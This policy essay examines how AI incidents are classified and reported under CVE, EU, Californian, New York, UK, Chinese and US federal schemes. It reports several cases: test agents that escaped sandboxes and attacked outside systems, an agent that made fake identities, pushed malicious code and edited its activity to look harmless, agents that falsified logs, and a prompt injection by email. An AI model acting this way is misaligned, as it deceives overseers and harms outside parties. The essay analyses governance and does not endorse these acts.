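The main public catalogue of software flaws is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0* describe as a voluntary, international effort. Software suppliers, researchers, bug bounty companies and others can become numbering authorities, which decide whether a reported problem is a vulnerability and, if it is, give it a CVE number. Each record names the supplier, the product and the affected versions, and includes the type of weakness or its impact, a description and at least one public reference. It need not include a fix, but it often names the fixed version, because administrators use the record to check whether their software is affected.

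Prompt injection in a named product can meet these requirements. In June 2025 Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, that let an attacker extract a user's data by sending a specially written email. This closely resembles the clinic's mailbox case, with an identifiable supplier and product and a loss of confidentiality. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

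A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies the kinds of mistake that lead to such flaws. According to Cisco, the list's first AI entries came from a working group of specialists. One entry, CWE-1427, covers software that puts outside input into a model's prompt without properly separating it from the developer's instructions. A CVE record for the mailbox flaw could therefore cite a standard type of weakness.

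A model's slurs, pathogen instructions and wrong drug doses usually do not qualify for a vulnerability record, because none of them involves a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. It may also be unclear which versions of a model tend to insult people, since further training can make insults rarer without ending them. The rules forbid a numbering authority to decide a case solely on whether the product uses AI, so a slur from a model is excluded for the same reason as a rude word in a spelling dictionary.

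Jailbreaks that work on many products can still reach the security community through a published note. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, published one in April 2025 on two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks low in severity on their own but warned that people could use them to get instructions on weapons, drugs and malicious software. A note like this suits a universal jailbreak better than a record for one version of one product, because CERT/CC can use it to warn many suppliers about the technique.

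The CVE programme has not settled all of these boundaries. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* record a discussion of the need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities differ from weaknesses and exploits. The board also encouraged work with suppliers' security teams on how to assign CVE numbers and sort reports for AI. The programme's other AI work concerns the use of AI to find flaws in ordinary software. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for a forum on that subject in July 2026, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes* (2026). The programme has also designed a pilot for AI companies whose models find vulnerabilities faster than its existing processes can handle. "AI vulnerability" can therefore mean either a flaw in an AI system or one that an AI system found in other software.

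### Serious incidents in European law

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its outcome. An incident or malfunction counts if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The cause can be an attacker, a malicious user or a mistake. If an AI assistant's advice leads to a fatal dose, the provider can therefore report it before knowing whether somebody tampered with the assistant.

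However, this duty applies only to providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that covers certain regulated products and listed uses such as emergency patient triage. They must report an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. The deadline is 15 days after they become aware of it, ten days if someone has died, and two days if the incident was widespread or disrupted critical infrastructure. An assistant that only answers email about appointments is probably not high-risk, even if a patient dies because of one of its answers. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the high-risk rules from that August to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

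Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these companies sets fixed deadlines for these reports. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

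### Injury and catastrophe in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text, which recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, without authority, if it results in death or bodily injury
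- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that the requirement of death or injury was a late amendment. Because of it, if a thief copies the weights of a model that could help start a pandemic, the developer need not report the theft as the first kind of incident until someone is hurt. Under the European code, a signatory would have five days to report it. The earlier warning is more useful because authorities could start looking for the thief and tell laboratories to check suspicious orders more carefully.

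This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve certain conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes information already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A textbook answer therefore does not count, even if it looks alarming, and the same is true under Anthropic's severity scale for cyber jailbreaks.

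Under the section on deadlines, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public may also report incidents, but the office is only required to review developers' reports.

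New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025, amended in 2026, and applies from January 2027. Its definitions now largely follow California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident to the state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on incident reporting by frontier developers.

Two non-binding schemes accept a much wider range of events. The OECD published a reporting framework in 2025 so that governments could describe incidents in the same way. It distinguishes AI incidents, which have led to harm, from AI hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD therefore calls a near miss a hazard, whereas safety engineers use "hazard" for the dangerous condition itself. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, accepts alleged harms and near harms, often from press reports.

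| Scheme | What triggers a report | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A vulnerability in an identifiable product | Anyone tells the supplier or another numbering authority | No legal deadline |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or another listed serious harm | The provider tells a national authority | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU code of practice | The same harms, or a serious cybersecurity breach | The model's provider tells the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
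| California's SB 53 | One of four critical safety incidents | The developer tells the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Largely the same incidents as in California | The developer tells the state | 72 hours |
| OECD framework | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to it | Whoever adopts the framework decides | None |
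| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm | Anyone tells the editors | None |

### The clinic's four cases after real harm

Suppose all four of the clinic's cases end badly. The employee sends the slur to a colleague, who needs treatment for anxiety. The stranger publishes letters from 3,000 patients. The pathogen kills 60 people, and the wrong dose kills one. Suppose also that the assistant's provider is a large developer covered by the American laws and the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, that the provider has signed the code, and that each harm happens where the relevant law applies.

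| Case | CVE record | EU code of practice | California and New York | OECD and AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slur | No | Within 15 days, but only if the harm to health is serious or the slur breaches rights law | No | Incident, if the slur harmed the colleague |
| The forwarded mailbox | Yes, for the flaw in the product | Arguably within 5 days as a cybersecurity breach, or 15 as a breach of privacy rights | No | Incident |
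| The pathogen | No | Within 10 days | Yes, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Incident |
| The wrong dose | No | Within 10 days, if the model caused the death | Probably not | Incident |

California's reporting rules may not cover the wrong dose. A death counts if it follows from a "loss of control", but a model that writes a wrong number in an otherwise ordinary email has not obviously escaped anyone's control. The developer would have a much clearer duty to report if the same model killed a patient by sending messages after the clinic had tried to shut it down. The difference hardly matters to the patient's family or to other clinics that use the model.

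If the pathogen had killed 40 people and seriously injured nobody else, the deaths alone would not have met California's threshold for a catastrophe. Some threshold is necessary, because an office that received a report of every harmful chatbot answer would struggle to find the serious ones. But if a weapon killed 40 people, officials would want to know before the next attack.

By contrast, several organizations may have to report the mailbox leak. Under European data protection law, the clinic has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority about a leak that puts patients at risk. The assistant's provider may have to decide within five days whether the leak was also a serious cybersecurity breach under the code. The provider may also publish a CVE record for the flaw, and a newspaper story about the leak may become an entry in the AI Incident Database. These reports serve different readers,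 so some duplication is useful. But if they don't share a reference number, a researcher who collects them all could count the same leak four times.

Every legal deadline also depends on somebody noticing the incident. If the poisoner used an ordinary account and his conversation passed every filter, the provider may learn of its part in the deaths only when the police ask for his records months later. A company with poor monitoring discovers fewer incidents and so has fewer to report.

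### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test that is hard to place in any of these schemes. AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data, inside a simulated computer network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability.

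One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, targeted a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, instead of the simulated network. It researched the project's maintainers and submitted a malicious change. It then created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried prompt injection on other people's AI coding assistants.

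The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's evaluators had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. They learned of the attack because AISI's security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI declared a security incident and stopped all the runs within an hour. It later told GitHub, the users the agent had contacted and other affected parties, and it published its account on 4 August.

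### A category for an attack without an attacker

By elimination, the incident was an accidental failure. None of the agent's worst acts was an offensive output, so there would have been little for a content filter to catch. Nobody had compromised the model through an injection or stolen password. The testers had asked for hacking, but only inside their own simulated network, and they were not trying to hurt anyone. Willison (2026) captures the oddity by writing that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies". AISI did not intend the attack, but the maintainer faced fake accounts and malicious code, as in any deliberate attack.

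Khlaaf's test, based on the direction of harm, works better here than one based on intent. AISI had a safety problem because the harm went from its agent to others, and the maintainer of the open-source project had a security problem because the harm came from outside. The remedies also came from both fields. Careful code review protected the project, and limits on internet access would have protected it even if the maintainer had been careless, though neither would explain why the model tried the attack.

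In October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of that question. AISI (2026) calls alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits) an additional dimension of the incident, but says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Mythos 5 had often reasoned that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. To test how much this belief mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the incident in a simulation with no internet access (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). On long tasks, software periodically replaces the older part of a model's record with a summary, which the model then works from. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and added to its summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection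 to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When it continued the task instead of answering, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section with an instruction not to attack, and it still attacked in three of 25 samples. They note that a real instruction would normally come from the developer or user, not from a summary. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would hurt real people.

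Anthropic's replays had similar results. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2 per cent of continuations from the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5 per cent when Anthropic added evidence that the developers were real. A false belief therefore cannot fully explain the attack. AISI cautions that it cannot tell whether the model's reasoning caused the behaviour or only justified what it was already doing.

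The model's excuses also matter for reporting, because a reporting deadline starts only once somebody notices the incident. Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may accept such an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident for that reason.

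### Would anyone have had to report it?

A CVE record would not have covered the incident, because the agent did not exploit a flaw in a product. If the maintainer had accepted the code, the project might have received a record, as the compression software XZ Utils did in 2024 after a contributor hid a back door in it. People would have learned from that record about the altered software, but not about Mythos 5's tendency to attack.

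The European definition requires serious harm, and AISI found none. California's law does not cover the event either, because nobody died or suffered bodily injury and the damage was far short of a catastrophe. The agent deceived people persistently, but the law's clause on deception covers only deception of the model's own developer, and the agent lied to a maintainer. The duty to report also falls on developers, and AISI was testing other companies' models. Only the voluntary schemes clearly cover the event. The OECD would call it a hazard, and the AI Incident Database could accept it as a near harm.

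A more damaging event that summer also went unreported under California's law. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service, escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI disclosed the hack voluntarily, but according to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

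The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the clause on deception and covers only those designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstates the exclusion when it explains that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Later in August, after the official had given his view, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had falsified parts of their activity logs. If they did so to escape OpenAI's monitoring, and if this showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, one could reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report it after all.

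The state's emergency office defends the narrow threshold by arguing that the law should not make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is fair, since the office would learn little about frontier models from a stolen laptop at OpenAI. But a model breaking into another company without instructions should be reportable even if nobody is hurt. A better threshold would cover any serious unauthorized action a model takes against outsiders, and require a faster report when someone is hurt. It would have covered both the AISI and the Hugging Face cases, as long as it applied to testers as well as developers.

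LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor ordered new safety rules in September because of the incidents. In November, he announced next steps towards mandatory standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company's request for a stronger SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California still has to make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government and decide how to sort what it receives.

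### One incident, ten runs or nineteen actions

Even a complete set of reports would be hard to count. AISI ran its challenge 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs, but it treats them all as one security incident, so a table could correctly give the total as one, ten or 19. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 per cent).

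The number of incidents a company reports also depends on how hard it looks, and a company that never searches could report none. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, where the company later found a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no others as serious.

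Similar events can have different causes. In Anthropic's four cases, a faulty set-up connected the models to the internet although they had been told they had no access. OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, and AISI opened the connection on purpose. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complains in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people have lumped these failures together. He thinks they had one thing in common, which was that nobody was monitoring the tests.

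From 2027, California's emergency office must publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders may see little else. The reporting form must cover the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It need not cover whether there was an attacker, who was harmed or how the model got access. Unless the office adds those questions, a stolen model, a poisoning and an agent that attacked strangers on its own could appear in the yearly report only as three critical safety incidents.

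## Regulation and public bodies: what follows from the label

A public body can usually act only on the problems that a law or a minister has assigned to it. If hidden text in an email makes the clinic's assistant leak patients' letters, a data protection authority can investigate. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose, that authority can do little, and a medical device regulator can act only if the assistant counts as a medical device. When a government classifies an AI failure as a matter of safety, security or content, it therefore also decides who will investigate it and with what powers, and some failures are left with no investigator.

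### Rules that keep the failures apart

NIST, the American standards institute that produced the taxonomy of attacks, also publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The first version, from January 2023, treats safety and security as separate properties. A safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". A secure system maintains "confidentiality, integrity, and availability" by preventing unauthorised access and use. Fairness, which includes managing harmful bias, is another property.

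In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI that lists twelve risks. Each of the clinic's four reports fits a different one. The slur falls under hateful content, the forwarded mailbox under information security, the pathogen under "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and the wrong dose under "confabulation", NIST's word for a confidently stated falsehood. But the information security entry covers both attacks on an AI system and attacks on others made with an AI system's help, which need different remedies.

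A detailed list also makes it easy to see what a government wants to remove. The Trump administration's July 2025 plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* reproduces, recommends that NIST delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. NIST could make these deletions without changing the entries on weapons or information security.

The EU's AI Act addresses the failures in several articles, and Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers both security and safety. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their behaviour, and to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", which can occur without an attacker. *For Policy's Sake*, an essay by a lawyer who works on AI governance for a large European company, is therefore only partly right to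 read Article 15 as the Act's core security rule and Articles 13 and 14, on transparency and human oversight, as safety rules.

The lawyer worries that regulators group safety and security together, and may then treat adversarial testing purely as a security matter, even when it is meant to prevent harm to people. The lawyer also reports meeting policy makers who think alignment is some kind of security ideal. A company that shared this belief could protect a medical model thoroughly against intruders and never check the doses it recommends. The essay concedes that strict categories could also discourage teams from working together.

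For the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and separately to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The Act defines systemic risk broadly, to include effects on "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The voluntary code of practice narrows this to four risks that every signatory must assess: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It has one commitment on safety measures, which limit what a model does, and another on security measures, which protect its weights.

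The EU AI Act regulates most synthetic content by requiring disclosure. Under Article 50, providers must mark AI-generated material so that software can detect it, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. A correctly labelled AI-generated slur complies with Article 50, but whether it is legal depends on other law, such as national rules on hate speech.

Britain's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, has the narrowest scope of these texts. It is voluntary and has thirteen principles, such as "Identify, track and protect your assets". Its introduction lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that distinguish AI from other software. A supplier to the clinic could follow every principle and still sell an assistant that invents doses, but the code's title doesn't suggest that it covers such errors.

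### China's security requirements for generative AI

China's interim measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid providers from generating content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image or promotes ethnic hatred, among other things. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must carry out a "security assessment". Much of this assessment concerns what the model writes, although the name might lead an English reader to expect a search for ways to break into the system.

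The 2024 version of the standard with *anquan* ("safety" or "security") in its title lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", and the others cover discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable content in sensitive services such as medical information. The same word therefore covers political content, slurs and wrong doses. A fuller national standard followed in 2025 in a series called "cybersecurity technology", and on its cover *anquan* clearly refers to network security.

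| Report | NIST's generative AI profile | EU AI Act | UK cyber code | China's 2024 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slur | Hateful content | No rule against the slur itself | Outside its scope | Discriminatory content |
| The forwarded mailbox | Information security, data privacy | Cybersecurity, if the system is high-risk | Indirect prompt injection | Privacy and personal information |
| The pathogen | CBRN information | Systemic risk, for the most capable models | Outside its scope | No entry of its own |
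| The wrong dose | Confabulation | Accuracy, if the system is high-risk | Outside its scope, unless an attacker caused it | Inaccurate content in medical services |

The Chinese list is more detailed than its title suggests, and it covers innocent medical errors, which the UK code does not. But the test can give those errors little weight. A provider must build a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the rest. Staff then check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions drawn at random, and 90 per cent must be acceptable. If only 40 of the 2,000 questions concern medicine and other sensitive services, about 20 will appear in a sample of 1,000, and a model that fails all of them can still score 98 per cent.

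The standard does include a check on excessive caution. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a second set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's politics, history and culture, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse every political subject. But the government still decides which answers are acceptable, and the provider must count it as a security failure if the model gives a user an accurate account of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

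### Britain drops "safety" from the name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The document says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but it also quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change".

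Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been working on bias. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in *AI Security Institute* that it had not, and argued that the new name better reflected what the team had always given priority. But a critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* accused the government of failing to address a range of harms that it had promised to tackle through the institute.

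Kyle did say where the excluded subjects would go. The department supports technical and social remedies for discrimination through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, and it has separate work on AI assurance (checking that systems are trustworthy). Neither obviously replaces a team with scientists, computing power and early access to unreleased models. A funding competition can fund a fairer recruitment tool, for example, without anyone testing the next frontier model for bias.

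The announcement also treats bias and freedom of speech as one subject. An assistant that offers later appointments to patients with foreign names has an accidental fault that may harm the patients who wait longer, but it breaks no content rule and suppresses nobody's speech. Ministers may well want to keep a scientific body out of arguments about which opinions a chatbot should express, but that is a weak reason to stop it from studying this kind of bias.

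Other accidental failures stayed within the institute's remit. Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and called the institute critical to dealing with them. The institute's later investigation of Mythos 5 was work of this kind. A reader who took "security" to mean only attacks by people would misjudge what the institute does.

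The OECD describes the change as an expansion, saying the institute added AI-enabled cyber threats and adversarial uses to its original work on frontier models. Both this account and the critics' can be right, because the institute gained a crime team while ministers excluded bias from its remit.

Supporters of the change mostly point to the institute's focus. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had concentrated on security from the start. In *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle told a select committee that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. A more practical argument is that specialists who can judge how much a model could help with a virus are scarce, and they have no special authority on political balance. A dispute over speech could also damage the cooperation that the institute needs from companies and the intelligence services.

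Critics had different concerns. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, described worries about the move away from safety. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* focused mainly on the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. AI Now, an American research group, read the partnership as a sign of government interest in using frontier models for defence, and warned that the models' vulnerability to cyberattack could endanger national security. On that view, the security label brings in a customer who wants to use the models, as well as the scientists who test them.

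### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, the U.S. AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name but remaining within NIST. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. In the next sentence, he promised that commercial systems would remain secure to "our national security standards". Carvao reasonably calls this language somewhat contradictory in *From safety to secure innovation*.

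The list of tasks is clearer than the slogan. CAISI would agree on voluntary tests with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would look for security flaws, back doors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. It would also represent the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the department considers burdensome. The statement does not mention bias.

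Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Later agreements support that reading for testing before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before deployment, and said the centre had renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit its new instructions.

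CAISI's instructions do not clearly cover ordinary errors, such as a wrong dose, or damage that an American model does on its own. CAISI is told to search for "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, but the models that broke into other organisations in the summer of 2026 came from American companies. It could examine those models' hacking ability as a capability that threatens national security. A test of ability alone, however, would not measure their readiness to hack without permission.

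Biology has a similar gap. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* distinguishes biosecurity, which aims to stop people from deliberately causing harm with pathogens, from biosafety, which deals with accidents and errors. It finds that work on AI and biology has largely concentrated on biosecurity. As AI lets more people attempt advanced experiments, some of them will be hobbyists or poorly equipped laboratories with no harmful intent. Suppose one of them asks a chatbot how to grow a virus for a vaccine project and gets correct instructions, but the virus escapes through a faulty seal. A filter built to detect people who intend harm might have correctly allowed the request, and preventing jailbreaks would not have fixed the seal. Better laboratory practice could also obstruct some deliberate misuse, which is another reason not to neglect it.

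The security framing also affects what outsiders can learn. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government early access to frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (A&O Shearman, *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*). That August the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but would not publish it (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The government has good reasons to hide the questions in a weapons test, but a list of the failures that the tests cover would help an attacker much less. Without that list, outsiders can't tell whether the government tests for anything besides attacks and weapons.

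### Censorship as a charge and as a practice

The old American institute is a poor example of censorship. It belonged to a standards agency with no power to regulate, and its agreements with developers were voluntary. Lutnick gave no instance of speech it had suppressed. A critic could point to NIST's profile, which lists hateful content and misinformation among its risks, and a company might well have trained its models to avoid disputed opinions to look responsible. But that complaint applies to the content entries and not to tests of whether a model can help somebody make a chemical weapon. Lutnick kept those tests in his statement.

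Chris Sestito, who runs the security company HiddenLayer, anticipated this in February 2025. He told Axios, in *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, that he was concerned people would see AI safety as a censorship issue, as in the arguments over social media, although it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Sestito does not want hard boundaries either, and warned against flippantly sorting problems into "the bias side" and "the content side". His caution is sensible for testers but less helpful to a politician deciding what to stop funding, who could cut the weapon test along with the slur rule if nobody has separated the two.

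The opposite mistake is to justify a rule about speech as a security measure. China's standard does so openly, and the American government has come close to it with foreign models. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on one of these models were on average twelve times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by a third party. That is a security finding in the ordinary sense, and it would concern anyone connecting the model to a mailbox. The same evaluation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

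The second finding is useful because a government has good reason to care about foreign propaganda, particularly if users don't realise where it comes from. But repeating an official line does not let an intruder in or leak anything, and the remedy is a different model or a warning to readers. Lutnick had condemned using security to police speech only four months earlier. A consistent policy would be to publish such results as findings about content and to put the same questions to models from every country.

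The US government has also made a content rule and labelled it more honestly. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality", according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The order does not accuse suppliers of anything, and a company that declines to comply loses the government as a customer. Reasonable people will still disagree about what neutral means, and a company that sells to the government may change the model it sells to everyone else.

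### The Pentagon calls Anthropic a supply chain risk

In early 2026, the US government took three actions against Anthropic after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to internetcases' *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic*, Trump directed agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to cut the company off from commercial relationships connected with the military, and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, declared the company a supply chain risk.

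The last measure is a security label. The statute that the department used defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. This describes an adversarial compromise, such as a hidden function in a chip that sends data to a foreign state. Anthropic's restrictions, by contrast, were terms in an open negotiation.

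Government lawyers argued in court that Anthropic had made itself untrustworthy by trying to limit military use, according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). The argument has some merit, because a commander needs to count on a model being available and would not want it to refuse an order during an operation. But the department knew about the restrictions in advance. It could have bought another company's model or used Anthropic's only for work the terms allowed, and neither choice requires suspecting sabotage.

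Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that the department had given "no legitimate basis" to infer from the company's insistence on restrictions "that it might become a saboteur", as quoted in *Anthropic Supply-Chain-Risk Designation Halted by Judge*. The department's records gave the company's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*. Lin concluded that the government was probably punishing speech. Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* reports that she also found that the government had probably violated due process and administrative law, including safeguards that Congress had written into the supply chain statute.

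The case is therefore good, though not settled, evidence of how a security label can be applied to a dispute that is not about security. The department had made a second designation under another statute, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Breaking Defense (2026) that lawyers disagreed about whether Lin's order covered it. Lin later blocked the designation permanently, but MeriTalk reports that an appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to suspend the Pentagon's restrictions while a parallel case continues, so the label still has some force there even though one court rejected the reasoning behind it.

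Anthropic's restrictions are also hard to place in the usual categories. They are misuse rules, like the ban on help with weapons, but they are meant to restrain a user that is a government acting under its own laws. Some people will find it alarming that a company can set limits on an elected government's armed forces, and others that a government can demand a model without limits. They disagree about who should hold power over military technology, and calling the company a saboteur doesn't settle that.

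### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
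- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The first layer names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so it covers the pathogen. Under it, companies should also make sure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. CAISI's instructions had not made clear where this kind of failure belonged, and the signatories had recent experience of it. In August, Meta had joined Anthropic and OpenAI in disclosing that one of its models had broken into a system during a test.

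The accord gives no comparable attention to attacks on the assistant itself. A company could stop its models from hacking other people's systems but leave them likely to follow instructions in a stranger's email. The accord also doesn't mention ordinary errors, such as giving the wrong dose of a drug. An internal auditor might decide that "alignment" includes such errors, although Khlaaf's distinction between alignment and safety counts against that reading. The accord also leaves out slurs and political bias, which is probably a strength in an agreement about frontier risks.

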